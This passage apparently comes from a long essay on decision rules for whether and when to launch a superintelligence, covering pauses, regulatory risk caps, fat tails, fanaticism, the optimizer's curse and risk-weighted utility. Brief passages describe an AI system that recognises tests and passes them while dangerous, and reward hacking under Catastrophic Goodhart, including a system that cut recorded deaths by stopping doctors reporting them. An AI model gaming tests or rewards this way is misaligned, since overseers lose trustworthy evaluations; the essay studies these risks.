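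One of Bostrom's readers compares this plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The comparison doesn't do justice to the calculation, but it does show the main weakness of the plan, which works only if the developers stop. They would have to hold back a finished and extremely valuable system for months while their competitors caught up. Nobody has measured the burst of safety progress expected during the pause. If it is small, developers who hurried will have given up years of earlier research for very little.

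### Launching only on good results

Choosing a date in advance also ignores information from later tests, which may show that a system is safer or more dangerous than people thought. In another version of the model, Bostrom replaces the fixed date with a policy for deciding after each test whether to launch. When the system is ready, the developers do not know its risk and consider seven values equally likely, ranging from 1 to 99 per cent and averaging 50 per cent. They run a test each time safety research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then revise their estimate before deciding.

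If the developers could run one of these tests immediately, a pass would lower their average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, because the most dangerous systems hardly ever pass, and a failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. Under this policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that the tests improve the expected outcome in his scenarios, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

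However, the model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail their tests, which may not hold for a system that recognises when it is being tested. If such a system passed, developers who believed the results would launch it sooner than if they had never tested it. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, which is easier to promise when no competitor is about to launch.

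### How a pause can backfire

The formulas treat the launch date as something people can simply choose. Bostrom stresses that nobody controls it, and he lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The main ones are:

- A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork without reducing the danger.
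- Development moves to less careful companies, less cooperative countries, secret projects or the military.
- Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict because they accuse each other of cheating.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- Governments build a system of enforcement that makes the world more totalitarian.
- The world stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have reduced.
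- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

One advocate of a pause replies online that most items on the list describe a pause that failed. He says a successful pause would also stop work on algorithms and would last until there was a consensus that it was safe to go on. He accepts that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but thinks a pause in 2026 is unlikely to be premature. He also points out that governments control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, and argues that large data centres are no harder to control.

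The last reply is good as long as superintelligence requires large data centres. If algorithms improved until ordinary computers were enough, enforcement would have to cover computers in people's homes. But dismissing the other items as failed pauses does not answer Bostrom, because anyone who campaigns for a pause may get a bad one, and the calculation should include that chance.

People might keep extending a pause without deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Something similar could happen if the people in charge were always too young and healthy to be in a hurry. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that governments might also ban AI outright, out of a fear like today's fear of human cloning.

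Supporters of a pause acknowledge this danger. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, which discusses Bostrom's earlier remarks, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the risk of waiting too long real but "far smaller" than the risk of not waiting long enough. The article itself puts the chance of a permanent halt above 1 per cent but, under certain conditions, below 10 per cent.

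We can compare that range with the formula. Suppose people must choose between launching now and starting a pause that could become permanent. If it did, they would live only another 40 years. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year, the pause is better as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below 24 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, that limit drops to less than 0.1 per cent, or to about 7 per cent with the more realistic, rising death rate. So at a starting risk of 20 per cent, the error in the death rate is large enough to change whether the pause is better.

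The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who pauses. Bostrom worries least about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's decision to put off its next training run resembles this, and shows how short such pauses are likely to be. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban could remove that exemption, but if it worked, nobody could continue, which makes a permanent halt more likely. Bostrom therefore sees some promise in a more limited deal, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their data centres were idle.

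### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

In a working paper from November 2026, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a limit on how late each advance may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake the regulated company. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap such as 1 per cent a month for each company. It estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

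A monthly cap on risk can still allow a high total risk. A company with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month would have a 26 per cent chance of causing one over 30 months.

Both promises can be kept only if safety research lowers the danger quickly enough. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's computing power, so the research takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be 12 months late, which leaves 30 months. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

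His solution is for the company to do safety research first and then do the development it would have done at full speed. The delay makes this easier because the company's computing power quadruples every year. At full speed, half of that power goes into making models more capable. A company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for the same work, and can put the rest into safety.

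Gan's policy reduces the chance of catastrophe in this scenario from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose as little as 4.1 per cent, under a version of the policy that needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start.

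Gan counts lost services but not the people who die during the delay. On his numbers, including those deaths would not change the verdict. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, while cutting the risk by 67 percentage points would save about 5.5 billion in expectation if a loss of control would kill everyone. If a loss of control would kill only one person in twenty, the same cut would still save 275 million. But if the risk at full speed were below about 0.8 per cent, and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, the delay could lose more lives than it saved, even if a loss of control would kill everyone.

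The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement, and the other main inputs are also the group's judgements. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, although his whole calculation depends on it. The regulator in his calculation also has to set the rules before finding out how much the research helps.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), as Gan summarises them, studied a regulator who does not know how people will learn about a technology's dangers. They found that a speed limit that adjusts as people learn more protects best against the worst case. A regulator who sets the pace of AI development faces both this uncertainty about the dangers and the problem Gan studies, which is how quickly research can reduce them.

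## Why expected values mislead when rare outcomes dominate

Suppose a system is certain to prevent 1 million deaths a year but also has a small yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths equal the deaths prevented when that chance is 1 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the system causes 800,000 expected deaths a year, which is 200,000 fewer than it prevents. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, it causes 1.6 million, which is 600,000 more than it prevents.

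Now suppose the true annual chance is 1 in 5,000 and the system runs for twenty years. The probability that nothing goes wrong is (1 − 1/5,000)^20, or 99.6 per cent, and the record would then show 20 million averted deaths and no harm. With the lower risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a clean record would be 99.8 per cent, which is hardly different. An assessor who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at 50.05 per cent after twenty clean years. Whether the system does more good than harm depends on this risk, and by the rule of three she would need about 24,000 clean years to show that it was below break-even.

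The objection so far concerns evidence, and someone who knew the true risk could still use the expected value. Other objections would apply even then. The average may not exist. Tiny chances of enormous value may outweigh everything else in the sum. The option with the best estimate is usually worse than it looks. An average over many possible worlds does not describe what happens in the only one we have. People often treat these objections as one, although they support different conclusions.

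### An average that may not exist

Mathematicians have argued since the eighteenth century about the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 dollars if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected value:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so by expected value a player should pay any price to enter. Yet half of all players win 2 dollars, and only one in 1,024 wins more than 1,024 dollars. The average also keeps rising with more games instead of settling, typically from roughly 10 dollars a game over a thousand games to 20 dollars over a million.

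Capping the prize makes the game's expected value finite. If the casino can pay at most about a billion dollars, the expected value is 31 dollars, and with a cap of about a trillion it is 41. The size of the cap makes little difference in this game, but it matters a great deal in other problems.

The economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change might be one of them. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved a result he called the dismal theorem. Suppose some harmful quantity follows a bell curve, whose tails shrink very fast, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Anyone who estimates the width from a limited number of observations has to allow for a small chance that the curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a new curve with fat tails, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes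 falls more slowly than exponentially. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain fat after any finite number of observations.

The other half of the theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption. As in Jones's model, this value is higher for poorer people and becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. For a disaster of size *s*, the value grows exponentially with *s*, while the probability falls only as a power of *s*. Suppose the value is e^*s* and the probability is proportional to 1/*s*^4. Then e^*s*/*s*^4 is about 2 when *s* is 10, about 3,000 when *s* is 20, and about 13 million when *s* is 30. The expected value adds up these products over all disaster sizes, so it is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up nearly everything it has today to be slightly better off in the worst futures.

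Weitzman did not take it literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, derived from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, and this made the results finite. But he objected that the answer depended on the minimum. In his example, a catastrophe that ends civilisation has a probability of 0.5 per cent. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, it is worth giving up 83 per cent of consumption to remove that risk. By the same formula, the share is 33 per cent if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption and 98 per cent if it is worth 10,000 times, and nobody knows which multiple is right for a whole civilisation.

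Economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that its conditions hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how fat the tail of economic disasters is. The frequency of falls dropped quickly enough with their size that, by his calculation, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion (Jones's gamma) were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

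That margin is smaller than it seems. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) gives 1.5 to 4 as the range economists use, and Nordhaus's own estimate for the worst collapses would lower the requirement to about 3.4. Also, none of the 188 countries died out, so their history provides little evidence about extinction.

Nordhaus makes a better argument, that a policy should be judged by how much it changes the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose asteroids pose an infinite expected loss, but no policy can stop the largest ones. The loss from those asteroids is the same whatever anyone does, so it should not affect the decision. An assessor of superintelligence therefore needs to estimate how much building it would change the chance of each extreme outcome, rather than the total risk from all causes.

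Pindyck agrees that the distribution may well have fat tails, but thinks economists worry too much about them. He compares two distributions of future warming that both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of more than 20 °C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 per cent with the fat-tailed one. In his model, warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level, and an extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 + *T*)^2 times what it is worth today. The expected value of that extra unit is 13 times today's value with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one.

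He then assumes that this worth stops rising at some temperature. If it stops at 6 °C, his formulas give 11.2 for the thin tail and 9.0 for the fat one, so the thin-tailed distribution now justifies more spending on prevention. If it stops at 20 °C, they give about 13 for the thin tail and 21 for the fat one. With a low cap, moderately bad outcomes matter more than extreme ones, and some moderately bad outcomes are more likely under the thin-tailed distribution.

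The replies remove the infinity, but Weitzman had already conceded that a cap would do so. They do not establish where the cap should be, and Pindyck's own figures show how much depends on it. Weitzman (2011) thought the debate had focused on technicalities, and afterwards described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas".

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention machines in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among exotic possibilities. Weitzman worried less about the others than about climate change, though he admitted this might be raw intuition. He had firmer reasons for worrying less about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. Superintelligence has no such record, so by his own test it belongs nearer to climate change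 than to asteroids.

If an assessor counts only the deaths of people alive today, the average exists because at most 8 billion people can die, so the dismal theorem doesn't apply to the 1-in-8,000 case. The problem returns if she includes future generations or lives worse than death, since neither has an obvious limit. She can set a limit, just as Jones's ceiling on the value of a year of life limits the benefits of wealth, but she should then show how much her verdict changes when she changes that limit.

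### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even when an average exists, it can depend almost entirely on one very unlikely outcome. In *Summary*, Harris describes a donor with £1,500 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets and would probably save a life with the donation. The other wants to simulate brains in computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, and admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the simulated future is large enough, the second charity has the higher expected value, however small its chance of success.

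Philosophers call this kind of preference fanaticism. They usually define it for gains, as the view that for any good outcome, a tiny chance of some large enough good is better. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) extends the definition to losses, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some bad enough disaster is worse. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be is a fanatic about both gains and losses.

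Fanaticism is hard to dismiss because the alternatives are also unattractive. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. A series of trades illustrates why. Someone with a plan that is certain to save a million lives is offered another that would save ten times as many, with 99 per cent of the original chance of success. That looks like a good trade. But if they keep accepting trades on the same terms, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 trades and about 1 in 540 million after 2,000.

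Someone who makes every trade gives up the certainty of saving a million lives for a tiny chance of an astronomical prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because she refuses a slightly smaller chance of success no matter how much larger the prize becomes. The only other option is to approve of every trade and still prefer the first plan to the last. That means denying transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

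Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is the least bad of these. People who reject it, he says, must turn down trades like the ones above. They must also either rank pairs of gambles differently when the pairs have the same structure, or let a minute difference in probability make an absurdly large difference to the ranking. For example, a rule that ignores any chance below 1 in a million gives full weight to a chance of 1 in 999,999 and none to 1 in 1,000,001.

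In his strangest example, an assessor thinks that the total value of history has a ceiling, and that each new life adds less as the total approaches it. Whether she should take a gamble today could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing she does can affect them. She might even reject the long shot before archaeologists discover anything about Egypt, while knowing that she would choose it whatever they discovered.

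These are serious problems, and any rule that caps value or ignores tiny probabilities has some of them. Wilkinson's argument makes fanaticism a respectable position, but the debate about superintelligence shows that we still can't use it to make decisions. Bostrom's 2013 claim about tiny reductions in extinction risk required a future of at least 10^16 lives. In a future that large, changing the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives, or ten years of the system's certain benefits. An opponent of building the system can say that it surely adds at least that much risk, and a supporter can say that it surely removes at least that much by protecting people from pandemics or war. If it removes 1.1 in a billion and adds 1.0, the net change in risk is worth a million lives in favor of building. If the figures are reversed, it is worth a million lives against building,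 and nobody can tell which case is true.

Including the lives that a much larger future could hold does not settle the comparison, because they can be counted on both sides. A supporter may argue that a superintelligence could settle the galaxy and create 10^30 lives, so that even a 1 in 10^20 chance of this is worth 10 billion lives. An opponent can reply that extinction would prevent those same lives. Someone who counts only one of these possibilities will reach a confident verdict just because they left out half of the sum.

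This doesn't make it fanatical to worry about extinction. The survey median was 5 per cent, and a risk of 1 in 8,000 a year adds up to 1.2 per cent over a century. These are ordinary probabilities of a very large loss, and only an extremely timid rule would ignore them. The objection applies to arguments that would still hold if the probability were a billion times smaller, because their conclusions don't depend on the estimate of the probability.

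### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Choosing between options by comparing estimates creates another problem, even when every probability is moderate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In the paper's example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate contains a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth that much less than it seemed. The average gap grows to 1.54 with ten options and about 2.5 with a hundred, because the highest of many estimates tends to contain a larger overestimate.

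The same thing happens with estimates of danger. Suppose a developer has ten designs, each with a true yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. Her test of each design is equally likely to give half the true risk or double it, so on average she slightly overestimates the danger. But there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one test gives half the true risk. If so, she will choose a design that seems to have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and conclude that it saves 200,000 lives a year on balance, when it really loses 600,000. Competition can have a similar effect even if no one compares designs. If ten companies each estimate the risk and launch when it looks acceptable, the first to launch will tend to be the one that underestimated it most.

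Smith and Winkler recommend moving every estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and moving it further when the estimates are noisier. If the true values of the options vary about as much as the errors do, and both follow bell curves, each estimate should move halfway to the average. The curse also weakens when one option really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty figures in their paper but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

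Moving an estimate halfway is too little when errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few of them are enormous. Suppose that out of 10,000 proposals, one would really save a billion lives, while fifty others only seem to because somebody made a bad assumption. A proposal that promises a billion lives then has a 1 in 51 chance of being the real one, so its expected value is about 20 million lives. Here the size of the claim is a reason to doubt it. This partly answers fanaticism, because many offers of astronomical value are more likely to be mistakes than real opportunities. However, Beckstead and Thomas's paradox also arises when everyone knows the probabilities exactly.

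Researchers have found the same pattern in the training of language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high score, or reward, from a second model that imitates human judgements of its replies. The reward is never a perfect measure of quality. To stop the model from exploiting the reward's errors, developers add a penalty, called the KL divergence, for moving too far from its behaviour before this training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked when that penalty is enough in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

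"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when a model is trained on an imperfect reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the result depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme ones are very rare, loosening the penalty allows the best policies to become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

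An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's replies mistakenly earns at least a million points, and training raises the frequency of such replies to one in 1,000. The average reward rises by at least 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because the other 999 in 1,000 replies are the same as before. If the errors had a light tail instead, with large ones becoming exponentially rarer, a one-in-a-trillion error might be worth 28 points. The same change in behaviour would then raise the average by only 0.03, and a high reward would have to come from something else, such as better replies.

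Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found that the errors looked light-tailed. They warn that this may not last, because heavy tails are common in the real world and future rewards may come from other sources. Their proof shows that a penalty on changed behaviour can fail completely when a few errors are large enough. The system that cut recorded deaths by stopping doctors from reporting them exploited an error of that kind. The proof concerns a particular kind of training, so it does not show that a superintelligence would behave this way.

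### One world instead of many

The last objection is that an expected value averages over many possible outcomes, but only one of them will happen. Suppose a player starts with 100 dollars and bets on repeated tosses of a coin. Heads increases her money by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. Each toss multiplies her money by 1.05 on average, so its expected value after 100 tosses is about 13,000 dollars. But a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets fifty of each is left with 52 cents. About 86 per cent of players lose money, while a few very lucky ones pull up the average.

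A quantity is ergodic if its average over time, for one person or system, equals its average across all the possibilities. The player's wealth is not ergodic. The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have often assumed that the two averages agree when they do not. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he claims that treating the difference carefully would resolve many of the field's puzzles.

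The gap between expected value and the likely outcome is widest when losses are irreversible. Suppose a civilisation can repeatedly take a gamble that doubles everything it values with probability 0.6 and destroys it with probability 0.4. Each gamble raises the expected value by a fifth, so a civilisation that maximises expected value keeps gambling for as long as it survives. After ten gambles, the expected value is 6.2 times the starting value, but there is a 99.4 per cent chance that the civilisation has been destroyed.

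Many economists are unimpressed by Peters's work. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised it in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, which appeared in the journal that had published him. Erasmus School of Economics, where Wakker and Wang work, says more bluntly in *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal* that the three showed his work to rest on "elementary misunderstandings". *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) argues that Peters never defines the economic problem he is trying to solve and that his approach has produced no falsifiable predictions.

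The critics are right that economics already has a tool for these cases. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should average the usefulness of money instead of the money itself, and suggested that usefulness grows with the logarithm of wealth. Someone who follows that rule declines the coin bet, because the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6 is negative. They also refuse the civilisation's gamble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, though that infinity brings back the problem of Nordhaus's asteroid. Expected utility theory also does not require a bet to be repeated, since its defenders derive it from principles of consistent choice that are meant to hold for a single decision.

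The argument removes one common reason for trusting expected value in a one-off choice, but it does not prove that expected value is the wrong guide. Imagine 10,000 worlds that each run the system with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. In a typical year, everyone in one world dies, killing 8 billion people, while the system averts about 10 billion deaths across the rest. An insurer covering all 10,000 worlds would accept that result. A single world has no others to pool the risk with, and the expected 200,000 lives saved per year matches neither a good year, in which the system saves a million people, nor the bad one, in which everyone dies.

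A yearly balance also leaves out the chance that there will be no next year. Small risks accumulate, so disaster would be practically certain if the system ran forever, but a world without the system would not last forever either. Opponents of building it sometimes mention only the first point. A useful comparison covers the chance of surviving a given period with and without the system, and what people gain while they survive.

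### How to recognise the fault in an assessment

The quickest check is to remove one outcome and see whether the verdict changes. With a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 5,000, the system causes an expected net loss of 600,000 lives a year, but without the catastrophe it saves a million. A hopeful outcome can dominate in the same way. The assessor who gave a cure for ageing a 10 per cent chance had a break-even risk of 79 per cent, which would fall to 33 per cent if she left the cure out. When removing one outcome changes the verdict, the conclusion depends on the evidence for that outcome, however much evidence there is about everything else. The verdict may still be right, since the rare outcome may be what people should worry about.

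Nordhaus uses building codes to explain a more thorough version. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes, down to 0.1 per cent a year, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance barely changes, the tail does not matter much. If it changes and then settles, the tail matters but the planners can still find an answer. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 and never settles, this method cannot give a best policy. The result in the 1-in-8,000 case settles as soon as the analysis includes the single catastrophe, but it does not settle when people defend an argument by assuming a larger future each time someone questions the last one.

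Simulations can hide the problem because their random draws may hardly ever include the rare outcome that matters most. If an assessor simulates 10,000 separate years with a true risk of 1 in 5,000, she should expect two catastrophes. But there is a 41 per cent chance that she gets one or none, which would make the average positive and the system look beneficial. Rerunning the simulation with different random numbers would expose this, because each catastrophe gained or lost would change the average by 800,000 lives a year. Weitzman similarly argued that climate simulations have to sample very far into the tail before anyone should believe their averages.

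The balance also depends on which probability is used from the range the assessor considers reasonable. If she thinks the yearly risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the balance runs from a loss of 7 million lives a year to a gain of 920,000. If she reports only the result for her middle guess, 1 in 10,000, readers see a gain of 200,000 lives a year and not the possible loss of millions. If that guess is for the design that looked safest out of twenty, the true risk is probably higher, unless she has already corrected for having picked it.

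## Choosing a decision rule

Two assessors can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence, because one follows expected value and the other wants to avoid the worst outcome. In a simple version of Bostrom's choice, everyone alive lives 40 more years if nobody ever launches a superintelligence. If someone launches it now, everyone dies at once with probability *x* and otherwise lives 1,400 more years. The assessor who follows expected value would launch if *x* is below about 97 per cent, while the one who wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse at any *x* above zero.

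### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Expected value depends on how good each outcome is and how likely it is. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may be more cautious than someone who simply maximizes expected value. Buchak thinks people also have to decide how much weight to give a guarantee of something decent against a chance of something better, and that reasonable people can decide this differently.

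Her two characters, Alice and Bob, would both rather have 50 dollars for certain than toss a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Standard theory can explain both choices only by assuming that extra money is worth less and less to them, which is false of Bob. The allowance for caution that lowered Bostrom's limit from 97 to 93 per cent also relies on Alice's reason.

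Buchak's theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, makes room for Bob. In the form that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* gives, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it:

value = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and so on. *P*₂ is the chance of getting the second-worst outcome or anything better. The function *r* turns each chance into a weight. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 90 per cent chance of an improvement counts as 81 per cent and a 50 per cent chance as 25 per cent.

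The worst outcome of the launch is immediate death, which has a value of 0, and the only improvement is 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*. Someone who squares the chance of success accepts the launch if

(1 − *x*)² × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 83 per cent.

A puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais gives a reason to want such a theory. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Most also prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. No way of valuing the money makes both preferences maximise expected utility, but squaring the chances makes them consistent. For example, if 5 million dollars is worth twice as much as 1 million, the 10 per cent chance of 5 million scores 0.020 against 0.012 for the 11 per cent chance of 1 million, and the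 certain million scores 1 against 0.990 for the gamble.

Explaining all caution by the falling value of extra money also implies implausible caution when the stakes rise. Buchak cites a result by Matthew Rabin about a person who maximises expected utility and, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. She must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so an assessor who wants to respect people's caution should not assume that it comes entirely from the falling value of extra money or extra years.

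### What moves the limit most

The table applies three rules to the same launch. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The second row assumes that years of life beyond the next 80 add nothing, roughly as on the "full cup" view. The last two rows use the full 1,400 years again and also count people not yet born, who each live 80 years. They assume that humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches and that a successful launch doesn't change the number of future people.

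| What counts | Expected value | Chance of success squared | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 years of the living | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| Only the next 80 years of the living | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| The living and 100 billion future lives | 57% | 34% | 0% |
| The living and 1 trillion future lives | 12% | 6% | 0% |

Squaring the chance of success lowers the first limit by 14 percentage points, ignoring years beyond 80 lowers it by 47, and counting a trillion future lives lowers it by 85. So for a moderately cautious assessor, the value of a very long life and the number of people counted affect the limit more than the attitude to risk does.

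Caution alone would lower the first limit to 50 per cent only if the assessor treated an even chance of 100 more years as no better than about 3 certain years. Few people who drive to work or have elective surgery are that cautious. But two moderate kinds of caution together lower the limit to 73 per cent, if each extra year is worth less than the one before, as Bostrom assumes, and the assessor also squares the chance of success.

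Maximin gives the same answer in every row because it ignores the benefits and the probabilities. It would rule out the launch even if *x* were one in a trillion.

### Being cautious on other people's behalf

A company that launches a superintelligence takes a risk on everyone's behalf. Buchak holds that someone who chooses for another person without knowing that person's attitude to risk should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supports a weaker version of this principle with the story of eight roped climbers. Their leader has no time to consult them before deciding whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back. All eight care equally about the summit and about injuries, and differ only in how much risk they would take. Pettigrew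 thinks the leader should turn back, even though the majority would go on.

His rule gives cautious people extra weight, but it does not give the most cautious person a veto. He says some people reasonably oppose nuclear power because of its dangers, yet a government may still build nuclear plants if most of those affected think the benefits are worth it. For superintelligence, his rule suggests a risk limit below the one the average person would accept.

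In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. They imagine two policies for Ann and Bob. Under the first, Ann is certain of a small benefit and Bob has a 1 per cent chance of a large one. Under the second, Ann has a 98 per cent chance of the small benefit, a 1 per cent chance of the large one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2 per cent chance of the small benefit. If both have preferences like those in Allais's puzzle, both prefer the first policy. But the chances can be arranged so that the two policies produce the same patterns of benefits equally often and differ only in who gets which benefit. An impartial official should then be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's preferences about risk probably do not show what is best for her.

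They argue instead that the leader of the climbers should turn back because nobody may expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general. It also means that a company could not justify launching superintelligence just by showing that most people enjoy a gamble, if those people had never agreed to this one.

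### When caution counts in favour of extinction

So far extinction has been the worst outcome, and caution has counted against launching. Pettigrew's main argument covers cases where something worse than extinction is possible. He compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to give humanity a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless extinction. The table gives his numbers, which he calls very speculative. Value is measured in years of extremely happy human life, and the last two columns show how a donation changes the probability of each outcome, in units of 1 in 10 billion.

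| Future | Value | Chance with no donation | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | 10^13 | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best, with a gain of about 2 billion happy years. The Quiet End Foundation is slightly worse than doing nothing, because it removes equal chances of the best and worst futures, which cancel out, and loses about 2,000 years from the middling one.

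Now suppose the donor is cautious and raises each chance to the power 3/2. She would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new bird species about the same as seeing 35 for certain. Small changes in the chance of the worst future would count about 1,000 times as much as equal changes in the chance of the best one. The Happy Future Fund adds only three times as much chance of the best future as of the worst, far less than the roughly 1,000 times needed to offset the added risk. She would therefore rank the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the fund last.

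With these numbers, the ranking is very sensitive to caution. An exponent of about 1.08 is enough to make the Happy Future Fund worse than doing nothing, and someone that cautious still values the even chance of 100 birds as much as 47 birds for certain. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. Many readers will decide that an argument for hastening it must have a false premise, and in another version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

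Buchak reached a less alarming result with the same theory. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that we should fund extinction prevention first, then the health of people alive today, then efforts to make a wonderful distant future more likely. Their results differ mainly because they treat different outcomes as the worst case, so an assessor who says she is risk-averse must also say which outcome she most wants to avoid.

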